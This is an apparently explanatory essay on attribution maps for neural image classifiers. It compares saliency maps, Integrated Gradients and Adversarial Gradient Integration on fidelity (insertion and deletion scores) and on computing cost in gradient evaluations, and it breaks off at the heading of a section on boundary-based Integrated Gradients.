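# Explaining image classifiers with adversarial examples: fidelity and computing cost

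## Attribution maps, adversarial examples and the two measurements

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "koala" or "fire truck". The class with the highest score is its prediction. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic steps whose weights come from training on labelled photographs. Researchers usually test them on ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 classes, or on CIFAR, which has much smaller images. A network can be very accurate on both without showing why it predicts a particular class, since it may have millions of weights and few of them correspond to anything a person could name.

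An attribution map is one way to look for those reasons. We can write the network as a function f that takes an image x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and returns the score of one class. The map is a list of n numbers, one per pixel, measuring how much each pixel contributed to f(x). People usually view it as a heatmap laid over the image.

The classifier's output f(x) is a single number, but an attribution map needs thousands. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that infinitely many maps are consistent with the same prediction. Different methods produce different maps. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

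Choosing between maps requires a standard, and the one used here is fidelity, which is how well a map matches what the network relies on rather than what a person expects to see. In one well-known case, a network told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A faithful map of its decisions would have to highlight the snow, even if that looks odd to a person who expects it to highlight the animal.

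The methods compared in the following sections use adversarial attacks and are meant to produce faithful explanations. They alter the image until the predicted class flips, then score each pixel by its contribution to the change. All of them build on two older ideas, the saliency map and Integrated Gradients.

### Saliency maps and flat outputs

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear classifier, whose class score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image. The weights of that function are the derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ of the class score f at the image, which together form the input gradient. The saliency map gives each pixel the largest absolute derivative among its three colour channels.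 Computing the map takes one run of back-propagation, which works out derivatives layer by layer from the output back to the input.

A gradient describes only what happens in the immediate surroundings of the image, and that is its weakness. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a network with a single input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Here ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore 0, so a saliency map assigns the input zero attribution, even though the input alone raised the output from 0 to 1. The output of a large network can flatten in the same way once there is enough evidence for a class, so the pixels that supplied the evidence may show up faintly or not at all.

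Gradients of deep networks are also noisy. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) fed a standard image network successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell. The gradient of the "barbell" score fluctuated much faster than the score. A map based on the gradient at one point is therefore noisy too.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's remedy was to add up gradients over a whole stretch of inputs. Their method, Integrated Gradients, needs a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of any signal. For images the usual baseline is all black. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the image and averages the gradient along the way, then multiplies the average for each pixel by the distance that pixel travelled:

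IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. In the flat example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the rise in the output.

A computer approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5% of the true value.

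They defended the method with axioms, meaning properties that any reasonable attribution should have, because no empirical test they could think of could separate errors caused by the altered test images, the network and the attribution method. The main axioms follow.

- **Sensitivity.** If the image and the baseline differ in one pixel only, and the network's outputs differ, that pixel must get non-zero credit. A companion rule requires zero credit for any pixel on which the function does not depend.
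- **Implementation invariance.** Two networks that return the same output for every possible input must get the same attributions, whatever their internal wiring.
- **Completeness.** The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the output at the image and the output at the baseline.
- **Symmetry.** If swapping two inputs never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the image and equal values in the baseline, they get equal credit.

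The saliency map violates sensitivity, as the flat example shows. Integrated Gradients satisfies all four. To prove completeness, let g(α) be the network's output at position α on the line. By the chain rule, the slope of g is the sum over all pixels of ∂f/∂xᵢ times (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). Integrating that slope from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′). Integrating each term of the sum gives that pixel's attribution, so the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′).

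The same argument shows that any smooth path from x′ to x, straight or not, gives a complete attribution, as long as each pixel's gradient is multiplied by that pixel's own movement at each step. The attributions add up to the same total for every path, but different paths can divide it differently among the pixels. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), the straight path gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is smaller than x₂ along the way. A path that raises x₁ to 1 before raising x₂ gives all the credit to x₂, because the output stays at 0 until x₂ starts to increase.

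Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight-line method is the only path method that preserves symmetry, and they call it canonical for that reason. Sarpong and Commey add that other paths can be justified under other sets of axioms. Several attack-based methods discussed below use other paths.

### The baseline problem

The axioms don't specify a baseline, and the choice of baseline can completely change the attributions. For example, suppose a network computes f = 2a + 3b for an image with two pixels, a and b, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The image is (1, 0), so a is white and b is black. The gradient is 2 for a and 3 for b everywhere, so the integral reduces to each pixel's weight times its change from the baseline.

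| Baseline | Credit to a | Credit to b | Total, f(x) − f(x′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Grey (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | −3 | −3 |

With a black baseline, pixel a raised the score and pixel b had no effect, while with a white baseline, a had no effect and b lowered the score by 3. Both maps satisfy every axiom, and each is correct relative to its own baseline.

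In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) distinguish the choice of baseline, which determines the total that the map has to explain, from the choice of path, which can only redistribute that total among the pixels. If the network is a sum of terms that each depend on one pixel, such as 2a + 3b, every path gives the same attributions.

The zero for pixel b in the first row is an example of "baseline blindness". If a pixel matches the baseline, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero, so the pixel gets no credit however much the network depends on it. With a black baseline, this happens to every black pixel. *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration* (Pan, Li and Zhu) shows this in a photograph of an Indian elephant standing in shadow, where Integrated Gradients left the elephant's dark body unmarked.

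Cui and Fan (2026) still defend the black baseline in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*. They compare it to the ground against which people measure a car's speed, which everyone assumes without saying so, and argue that black is assumed in the same way because pixel values count up from zero. This is a fair account of how images are stored, but a less convincing one of what a network treats as absence, since a network can respond to darkness as readily as to light. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that an image of pure noise conveys absence just as well as a black one, and Pan and colleagues asked why, in that case, anyone should prefer black.

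### Adversarial examples

Pan, Li and Zhu's alternative comes from research on the security of neural networks. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that the network predicts a different class, and the change is often too small for a person to notice. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed the effect to many small changes adding up. If a unit in the network computes a weighted sum of n inputs whose weights have average size m, then shifting every input by a tiny amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, increases the sum by ε × m × n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values, so with m = 0.01 and ε = 0.007, for example, the sum increases by more than 10, although no single value changes visibly.

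The same reasoning gives a quick attack. Let L(x, y) be the loss, a number that is large when the network's output for image x fits the class y badly. The gradient of the loss shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would make matters worse. The attack keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction:

x + ε · sgn(∇ₓL(x, y))

This is the signed-gradient step, and it requires computing one gradient. If the loss were linear, no other change within the limit of ε per pixel would increase it more. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the prediction of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, with ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record.

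The loss is only roughly linear, however, so one big step can miss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps of size η and computes a fresh gradient before each of them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it in this form:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + η · sgn(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)) )

Π is the projection, which moves the result back into the set of permitted images whenever a step has left it. If each pixel may move by at most ε, the projection clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.50, with ε = 0.03 and η = 0.02, and the sign is positive twice in a row. The first step takes the pixel to 0.52. The second would take it to 0.54, but the projection brings it back to 0.53.

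As written, the attack is untargeted. It raises the loss of the correct class without aiming for a particular wrong class. A targeted attack uses a wrong class chosen in advance and steps against the gradient of that class's loss to lower it. Either attack succeeds when it crosses the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from up to 100,000 random points around the same image, using CIFAR pictures and handwritten digits. The final losses were similar, but the end points lay about as far apart as random points in the permitted region, in directions nearly at right angles to one another. A single attack therefore measures fairly well how vulnerable the network is at an image, but it finds only one of many places where the network fails.

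### An adversarial example as the baseline

Adversarial Gradient Integration starts its path from an adversarial example, and was the first method to use attacks in this way. Pan, Li and Zhu, who developed it, argue that the network and the image together determine the adversarial example, whereas the user picks a black or blurred reference by taste. The resulting explanation accounts for the difference between the predicted class and a class that the network nearly predicted, rather than the difference between the photograph and a black image.

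Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, reach a similar conclusion with a geometric argument. A linear classifier has one flat decision boundary, and the direction perpendicular to it explains every decision. A ReLU network's boundary is made of many flat pieces. The gradient at an image may be perpendicular to the extension of a piece that lies elsewhere, and so have little to do with the boundary nearest the image. They take it as a sign of this that repeated small attack steps usually work better than one large step. A line to the image from a distant black image crosses many regions that may be irrelevant to the decision, while a short line from a nearby adversarial example stays among the relevant boundaries.

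In the two-pixel network, suppose the predicted class changes once f falls to 1. If pixels could be darker than black, a signed attack on the image (1, 0) would lower both pixels equally and reach the boundary at (0.8, −0.2), where f = 1.6 − 0.6 = 1. Integrated Gradients from that point gives 0.4 to a and 0.6 to b, so both pixels now get credit, in the 2:3 ratio of the network's weights. But if the attack has to use real pixel values, it cannot lower b, which is already black. It has to darken a to 0.5 instead, and the attributions are 1 for a and 0 for b. Baseline blindness can therefore remain after the baseline changes, at least for pixels already at the end of their range.

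There are also objections in principle to using adversarial examples as baselines. Sundararajan and colleagues warned against it as early as 2017. In their example, a picture of a microscope is altered until its "elephant" score is zero, then used as the baseline for a picture of an elephant. The resulting map could contain traces of the microscope. This is mostly not a problem when the attack starts from the elephant picture itself, because no other object is introduced. Samek and colleagues raise an objection that still applies in that case. They want a reference point close to real data, but argue that it should not be an adversarial example, because adversarial examples have no meaningful visual difference from the original and result from the network overreacting to small disturbances.

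Someone who wants to know which visible features led to the decision has reason to distrust an explanation based on the network's overreaction. The overreaction is a weaker objection to the method's fidelity, in the sense used here, because it is part of how the network behaves.

### Insertion and deletion scores

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the two most common measurements of fidelity. Both use the attribution map only to rank the pixels. The deletion score is the area under the curve of the predicted class's probability as pixels are removed from the image, most important first. If the network relies on the highest-ranked pixels, the probability drops early and the area is small. The insertion score is the corresponding area when pixels are added to an empty or blurred image in the same order. A good map makes the probability rise early, so the area is large.

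In an invented example, an image has four pixels, A to D. A and C belong to a cat, and B and D belong to the background. With no pixels present, the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.1. Adding A alone raises it to 0.7, B alone to 0.5, and A and B together to 0.9. C and D don't affect the probability. Map 1 ranks the pixels A, B, C, D, and Map 2 ranks them C, A, D, B.

| Pixels added or removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
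|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1, insertion | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Map 1, deletion | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Map 2, insertion | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| Map 2, deletion | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.60 |

Each step covers a quarter of the image, so the area is the sum of four strips, each 0.25 wide and as high as the average of the values at its two ends. The insertion score of map 1 is 0.25 × (0.4 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.9) = 0.75. Map 1 is better on both scores.

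Map 1 would lose to map 2 on a localization score, which measures how much of a map falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. The two highest pixels of map 2 are both on the cat, while the second-highest pixel of map 1 is in the background. But a network might recognise a car by the road beneath it, and a localization score would then penalise a map for correctly highlighting the road. Petsiuk and colleagues devised their scores partly because of this problem.

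Computing the scores requires choosing what a missing pixel looks like. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko used a constant colour for deletion, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For insertion, they started with a heavily blurred copy of the image, because the outline of a region inserted on a plain canvas can itself look like an object. An oval patch, for example, may be classified as a balloon. Pan and colleagues started with a blank image instead. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) favours deletion, arguing that insertion starts too far from the real input.

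These scores can measure how much the choice of baseline matters. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports DiffID, the insertion score minus the deletion score, for Integrated Gradients on 500 ImageNet images. DiffID was 0.156 with an all-zero baseline, 0.272 with an image of average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the input. With the same network and straight path, changing the baseline nearly doubled the score.

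Kavak and Wachinger exploited this without an attack. They drew baselines from Gaussian noise, clipped them to the valid pixel range and averaged the straight-line attributions. Their method ranked first among 15 on seven of nine measures, and it is a natural comparison for any method that needs an attack.

### Gradient evaluations and throughput

The other measurement is how much computation a method needs. The unit throughout is the gradient evaluation, which is one forward pass through the network to get the output and one backward pass to get the gradient, for one image. A saliency map takes one gradient evaluation. Integrated Gradients takes one for each point on its path, or 20 to 300 in the range that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan recommend. Averaging over 16 random baselines multiplies that number by 16. A PGD attack takes one gradient evaluation per step.

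Papers more often report throughput, the number of images a method explains per second (FPS) on stated hardware. Users notice throughput, but it also depends on the graphics card, the network's size and how much of the work runs in parallel. Pan and colleagues needed about 15 seconds per image on an Nvidia GTX 1080 card and estimated that running the attacks in parallel would take under one second. This would increase throughput roughly fifteenfold with the same number of gradient evaluations.

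Running more attacks reaches more of the decision boundary, and a map that draws on more of the boundary is more likely to match what the network relies on. But more attacks also require more gradient evaluations. Twenty attacks of twenty steps each need at least 400, while a saliency map needs one.

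## Adversarial Gradient Integration: one attack for each of many wrong classes

Integrated Gradients requires the user to choose a baseline and a path. Adversarial Gradient Integration (AGI) obtains both by running an adversarial attack on the image it explains. Pan and colleagues first considered a simpler design, in which steepest descent lowers the probability of the predicted class and the end point serves as the baseline. Ideally, every class would be equally likely at the end point, but in practice one wrong class usually dominates, and nobody controls which one. The map would then explain only why the network predicted "koala" rather than one other class, such as "polecat".

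Adversarial Gradient Integration (AGI) runs a separate targeted attack toward each of many wrong classes, on the reasoning that classifying an image as a koala amounts to telling it apart from all the other classes. Each attack yields a map for one pair of classes, and AGI adds the maps together.

### The two procedures

Let f_t be the probability of the class t that the network predicts, which Pan and colleagues call the true class, and let f_c be the probability of a wrong class c. The first procedure makes the map for one wrong class, given a step size ε and a maximum number of steps m:

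1. Start at the original image, with zero credit for every pixel.
2. At the current image, compute the gradient of f_c and the gradient of f_t.
3. Form the step d = ε · sgn(∇f_c), which moves every pixel by ε in the direction that makes the wrong class more likely.
4. For each pixel, multiply its entry in ∇f_t by its entry in d, and subtract the product from the pixel's credit.
5. Add d to the image.
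6. Go back to item 2, unless the network now predicts c or the attack has taken m steps.

The second procedure makes the full map:

1. Draw k wrong classes at random.
2. Run the first procedure once for each of them, always starting from the original image.
3. Add up the k maps.

As a formula, the credit of pixel i is

AGIᵢ(x) = − Σ_c Σ_s ε · sgn(∂f_c/∂xᵢ) · ∂f_t/∂xᵢ

where c runs over the sampled classes, s runs over the steps of each attack, and both derivatives are those at the image that the attack has reached by step s. The gradient of the wrong class decides where the attack goes, and the gradient of the predicted class decides how much credit each pixel earns on the way.

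The minus sign is needed because the attack moves away from the image, while a path method adds up gradients on the way toward it. If the koala probability has a gradient of 0.3 at some pixel and the attack darkens that pixel by 0.05, the step lowers the probability by about 0.015, and the pixel gets a credit of 0.015. If the gradient were −0.2, the same step would raise the probability by about 0.01, and the pixel would get a credit of −0.01.

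The credit from one attack, summed over all pixels, approximately equals the fall in f_t between the original image and the end of the attack. This is the completeness property of Integrated Gradients, with the end of the attack as the baseline. It is approximate because the procedure treats the gradient at the start of each step as constant throughout that step. If the koala probability falls from 0.9 to 0.4, the map for that attack adds up to about 0.5, and twenty such maps add up to about 10. Wang and colleagues describe AGI in their survey as averaging the maps over the sampled classes, whereas Pan and colleagues add them. This choice does not affect insertion and deletion scores, which depend only on the ranking of the pixels.

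Pan and colleagues define a targeted adversarial example as the closest altered image that the network assigns to the target class, but their procedure doesn't look for the closest one. Unlike the PGD attack it is modelled on, the procedure as printed has no projection to keep the image near its starting point. With their step size of 0.05 and limit of 20 steps, a pixel that moves in the same direction at all 20 steps changes by 1.0, the whole range from black to white if pixel values run from 0 to 1. An attack may also run out of steps before it reaches its target class. The final image may then not be adversarial, but the procedure still adds that attack's credit to the sum.

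### The koala and the tree trunk

The maps for single wrong classes can be used to answer a narrower question than the full map. Pan and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a koala on a tree. The map highlighted only the koala's body when the attack aimed at "toilet tissue", but it also highlighted part of the tree trunk when the attack aimed at "polecat". They suggest that the trunk helps the network rule out a polecat because polecats don't live in trees.

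This explanation is plausible, and it couldn't have come from a map with a black baseline, because a black image doesn't represent any particular rival class. But it rests on one photograph and on what a person knows about polecats. Pan and colleagues could have tested it directly by covering the trunk and checking whether the score for "polecat" rose relative to the score for "koala", but they don't report doing so.

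### The argument from probabilities that sum to one

The case for adding the maps together starts from a simple identity. The class probabilities sum to 1 for every image, so changing a pixel can't change their sum, and their gradients must cancel:

∂f_t/∂xᵢ = − Σ_c ∂f_c/∂xᵢ

Here c runs over all the wrong classes. Any increase in the koala's probability lowers the combined probability of the other classes by the same amount. Pan and colleagues conclude that explaining the choice of one class is equivalent to explaining the rejection of all the others. They then explicitly assume that the sum of the AGI maps for all wrong classes is equivalent to the negative of the Integrated Gradients map.

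Integrating both sides of the identity does show that the map for the predicted class equals minus the sum of the maps for the wrong classes, if each map tracks its own class's probability and all the maps use the same path. AGI meets neither condition, because it tracks the predicted class's probability in every map and uses a different path for each wrong class. The minus sign in the assumed relation is also wrong, because an AGI map has a positive total whenever the attack lowers the koala probability, and an Integrated Gradients map has a positive total whenever the koala is more probable in the photograph than in the baseline.

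An invented example shows what happens at the first step, before the paths have separated. The network has three classes, the image has two pixels, a and b, and the step size is 0.05.

| | Pixel a | Pixel b |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of "polecat" | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| Gradient of "toilet tissue" | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gradient of "koala" | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Credit from the step toward "polecat" | 0.0155 | 0.0095 |
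| Credit from the step toward "toilet tissue" | 0.0155 | −0.0095 |
| Total credit | 0.0310 | 0 |

The first three rows satisfy the identity, but pixel b ends with no credit even though the koala probability clearly depends on it. The attack toward "toilet tissue" brightens b because doing so raises that class's probability very slightly. The signed step changes b by the full 0.05 despite this small effect, which cancels the credit from the attack toward "polecat".

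If each step were proportional to the gradient itself instead of its sign, the identity would apply, and the first-step credit for each pixel would be proportional to (∂f_t/∂xᵢ)². This is the square of the saliency map, the method AGI was meant to improve on, and it ranks the pixels of a single-channel image exactly as the saliency map does. After the first step, the attacks have reached different images. The identity still holds at each image, but it doesn't relate the gradients at one image to those at another.

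The sum may still be useful, because a pixel that receives credit in many attacks is probably one that the network relies on. That is a reason to test the maps, and the identity can't replace such a test.

### How much each wrong class should count

The table also shows a problem with weights. Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?*, worked out how much each wrong class matters to the gradient of the predicted class's probability. Let y_c be the logit of class c, the raw score that the network computes before the softmax function turns all the scores into probabilities. Then

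∇f_t = f_t(1 − f_t) · (∇y_t − Σ_c α_c ∇y_c)

where α_c is the share of class c in the probability left over for wrong classes. If the network gives "koala" 0.9, "polecat" 0.08 and "toilet tissue" 0.0001, the share of "polecat" is 0.8 and that of "toilet tissue" is 0.001. Near rivals count for almost everything.

AGI weights the classes almost equally. An attack ends when its target becomes the most probable class, so the koala probability can't be above 0.5 by then. Starting from 0.9, every successful attack therefore contributes a total of roughly 0.4 to 0.9, whether its target was a likely alternative or a class with a probability near zero. The gradient of f_t still reflects the correct shares, but the step directions don't.

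Random sampling adds to the problem because a draw of 20 from ImageNet's 999 wrong classes includes the closest wrong class only 2% of the time. Pan and colleagues argue that the sample is good enough because wrong classes share features. For example, telling a cat from a Labrador probably uses much the same evidence as telling it from a shepherd dog. They also say that choosing classes by meaning might allow a smaller sample, but they didn't try it.

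There is some evidence from methods other than AGI that the weights matter. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated an experiment of Wang and Wang's on nine ImageNet networks, changing images in small signed steps along four kinds of gradient. Steps along the weighted contrast in the formula above, or along a contrast with only the class's closest rival, raised the class's probability and the network's accuracy. Steps along the plain logit gradient, or along a contrast that weighted all wrong classes equally, mainly raised the class's logit. With so many classes, each one's equal share is too small to have much effect. The result suggests that it would be worth comparing AGI attacks on the two or three nearest rivals with attacks on twenty random classes.

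The identity also fails for logits, which need not add up to any fixed number. Wang and Wang point out that classifiers written in PyTorch, a common programming library, usually output logits, and that people often apply explanation methods designed for probabilities to them unchanged. When AGI is applied to logits, even the single-point version of the argument fails.

### The path through feature space

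AGI follows the attack's curved path back to the image, although a straight line from the same end point would be simpler. Pan and colleagues justify the curve using the learned features in the network's penultimate layer. The final layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of these features. They want the shortest path between the adversarial example and the image in this feature space, because a detour could bring in evidence about unrelated classes. The weights are constant, so steepest ascent in feature space follows a straight line. From this, they infer that steepest ascent in pixel space follows the corresponding curve.

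Steepest ascent on the pixels generally doesn't follow a straight line in feature space. Take a network with two pixels and two features, φ₁ = x₁ and φ₂ = x₂², whose score is φ₁ + φ₂. Steepest ascent in feature space raises both features at the same rate. In terms of pixels, the score is x₁ + x₂² and its gradient is (1, 2x₂). A small move along that gradient changes the features in the ratio 1 to 4x₂², which is 1 to 1 at x₂ = 0.5 but 1 to 4 at x₂ = 1, so the path bends in feature space. Replacing the gradient with its sign gives a ratio of 1 to 2x₂, so that path bends too. Pan and colleagues correctly remark that steepest ascent works whether or not the last layer is linear, but the claim that its path is the shortest depends on the path being straight.

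They compared the curved path with a straight one from the same adversarial examples. The straight path gave sparser heatmaps, with the high values scattered over the image instead of concentrated on the object. They took this as a sign that an unsuitable path causes sparse maps. But they published no insertion or deletion scores for the straight version, and a sparse map can still be faithful.

Every path gives the same total, so completeness can't determine which path is right, and a path with loops can split that total between the inputs as unevenly as we like. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives the example of F = y₁y₂, going from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The straight line credits each input with 0.5, while a path that first goes clockwise around the edge of the unit square n times and then follows the straight line credits them with 0.5 + n and 0.5 − n.

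An attack that steadily raises the probability of its target can't return to its starting point, so AGI won't produce loops like these. But a single pixel can reverse direction, because the attack recomputes every sign at every step. Sundararajan and colleagues considered paths on which each input moves in only one direction. Suppose a pixel darkens by 0.05 where the koala gradient is 0.3, then brightens by 0.05 where the gradient is 0.1. The first change adds 0.015 to the pixel's attribution and the second subtracts 0.005. The pixel ends with an attribution of 0.010, although its value is the same in the adversarial example as in the photograph. Integrated Gradients would give it exactly zero.

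Pan and colleagues claim that AGI satisfies three axioms: sensitivity, implementation invariance and completeness. They do not claim symmetry, which a curved path generally breaks. AGI also does not satisfy linearity, the rule that the map for a weighted sum of two functions is the weighted sum of their maps. Linearity holds when the path is fixed in advance, but AGI's path depends on the network, so changing the function also changes the path.

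### The cost of 20 attacks

For ImageNet, Pan and colleagues used 20 wrong classes and at most 20 steps per attack. Each step needs one gradient for the wrong class and one for the predicted class, so an image needs at most 20 × 20 × 2 = 800 gradient evaluations. It needs fewer if any attack reaches its target early. The two gradients in a step can also share one forward pass, which makes the maximum 400 forward and 800 backward passes.

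Adversarial Gradient Integration took 15 seconds per image (about 0.07 images per second) with the ImageNet network InceptionV3 on a GTX 1080, so a test on 1,000 images would take a little over four hours. The estimate of under one second for parallel attacks is consistent with this timing, since 15 seconds divided among 20 attacks is 0.75 seconds each. It assumes that the card can process 20 images at once in about the time it needs for one. Running the attacks in parallel can't shorten any single attack, because each step starts from the image that the previous step produced.

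Papers don't always count all of this computation. *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2023) lists AGI as needing one path of 20 steps, although its experiments used 20 wrong classes.

### Scores on 1,000 images

Pan and colleagues tested AGI on 1,000 ImageNet images with InceptionV3 and with ResNet152, a deeper network. They varied the number of wrong classes and compared the results with Integrated Gradients from a black baseline and with the plain saliency map. The cost column gives the maximum number of gradient evaluations at 20 steps per attack. For Integrated Gradients, it gives the usual range because Pan and colleagues didn't state how many points they used.

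| Method | Cost | InceptionV3 insertion | InceptionV3 deletion | ResNet152 insertion | ResNet152 deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 20–300 | 0.294 | 0.032 | 0.262 | 0.030 |
| Saliency map | 1 | 0.537 | 0.036 | 0.407 | 0.056 |
| AGI, 1 class | 40 | 0.408 | 0.043 | 0.405 | 0.044 |
| AGI, 5 classes | 200 | 0.503 | 0.043 | 0.475 | 0.052 |
| AGI, 10 classes | 400 | 0.532 | 0.046 | 0.489 | 0.056 |
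| AGI, 20 classes | 800 | 0.561 | 0.048 | 0.503 | 0.060 |

AGI has much higher insertion scores than Integrated Gradients on both networks, even with a single attack. But on InceptionV3, the saliency map scored 0.537 with one gradient evaluation, which is better than AGI with 10 classes and up to 400 evaluations. With 20 classes, AGI scored 0.024 higher than the saliency map, using up to 800 evaluations. The saliency map also has a better deletion score than AGI with 20 classes, so AGI's lead shrinks to 0.012 if we subtract deletion from insertion.

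The extra computation helps more on ResNet152. With one attack, AGI roughly matches the saliency map on insertion and beats it on deletion. With ten attacks, it matches the saliency map on deletion and is better by 0.082 on insertion. Whether AGI is worth the extra computation therefore depends heavily on the network, and two networks are too few to show which kind benefits.

The insertion score was still rising when the test stopped at 20 classes, although Pan and colleagues describe it as converging once the sample of classes is large enough. They calculate that on InceptionV3 each extra class adds about 0.014 between 1 and 10 classes but only 0.003 between 10 and 20. However, going from 5 to 10 classes adds 0.029, the same as going from 10 to 20, and on ResNet152 both doublings add 0.014. These equal gains suggest slow, continuing growth, and a test with more classes would be needed to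 show where the score levels off. The heatmaps changed little after 10 classes, at least to the eye.

The deletion score, meanwhile, gets worse with every increase beyond 5 classes. From 1 to 20 classes it rises from 0.043 to 0.048 on InceptionV3 and from 0.044 to 0.060 on ResNet152, where AGI with 20 classes has the worst deletion score of any method. Pan and colleagues give deletion little weight because very small scores are unreliable. Removing a few scattered pixels can act as an adversarial attack and make the probability collapse, even if those pixels carried little of the evidence. This is a fair reason not to prefer Integrated Gradients for its deletion score of 0.032.

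A similar doubt applies to insertion. A method that produces smoother, more compact maps can score higher without matching the network any better, because a compact patch on a blank canvas may already show a koala's face, while the same number of scattered pixels wouldn't resemble anything. Adding up 20 maps probably smooths them, which would explain why insertion rises while deletion worsens. Blurring the saliency map and scoring it again would have been a simple way to check. Pan and colleagues interpret the insertion score as a measure of the ability to detect the target object, which is closer to localization than to fidelity.

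### Later tests of the same settings

The table gives no error bars, and AGI's scores vary from run to run because it chooses classes at random. Two later experiments by overlapping groups of researchers give some idea of how stable the results are. The first is in *Interpretable Machine Learning and Applications*, the 2022 dissertation of AGI's lead author, Pan, which reprints the original table in one chapter and tests AGI again in the next. The second is Li and colleagues' comparison on 5,000 images. Both kept the step size of 0.05 and the 20 wrong classes. The table below shows the insertion scores of Integrated Gradients (IG) and AGI.

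| Test | Images | InceptionV3, IG | InceptionV3, AGI | ResNet152, IG | ResNet152, AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 1,000 | 0.294 | 0.561 | 0.262 | 0.503 |
| Pan | 1,000 | 0.238 | 0.483 | 0.185 | 0.402 |
| Li and colleagues | 5,000 | 0.375 | 0.480 | 0.332 | 0.480 |

AGI beat Integrated Gradients in every test, so that result looks solid. The size of its lead looks less reliable, since on InceptionV3 it was 0.267 in the first test, 0.245 in the second and 0.105 in the third. Li and colleagues averaged the results of one round of tests that replaced missing pixels with black and another that used a blurred copy of the image, which may explain part of the change. Between the first two tests, AGI's score on InceptionV3 fell by 0.078, more than three times its original lead over the plain saliency map. Neither of the later tests included the saliency map, so that lead remains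 unconfirmed.

Li and colleagues did include SmoothGrad, which averages the saliency maps of several noisy copies of the image. With 20 copies, it needs 20 gradient evaluations. On InceptionV3, its insertion score was 0.465, close to AGI's 0.480, although AGI had the better deletion score, at 0.059 against 0.079. On ResNet152, SmoothGrad's insertion score was much lower than AGI's, at 0.380 against 0.480. In the original test, too, a gradient method that needed little compute scored nearly as well as AGI on InceptionV3 but not on ResNet152.

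In the dissertation, Pan also criticises AGI on the grounds that a slightly different starting point can lead to a completely different attack path. The published procedure always starts from the image itself, so the same image always gets the same path toward a given class, but two nearly identical photographs could still receive different maps.

The last piece of evidence is a pair of sanity checks. In the first, Pan and colleagues replaced the network's trained weights with random ones. In the second, they randomised the image's label. A map that stays the same under either change can't explain the network's decision and may only trace edges in the picture. AGI's map changed substantially both times. Guided Backpropagation, an older method that passes only non-negative gradients back through the network, produced much the same map after the label changed. AGI passed both checks, but the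 evidence is a single published example, judged by eye. AGI's maps also vary with the random draw of classes, so a stricter check would measure how much two maps of the same image and network differ, then test whether randomising the weights changes the map by more than that.

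## Boundary-based Integrated Gradients: a search for the nearest boundary

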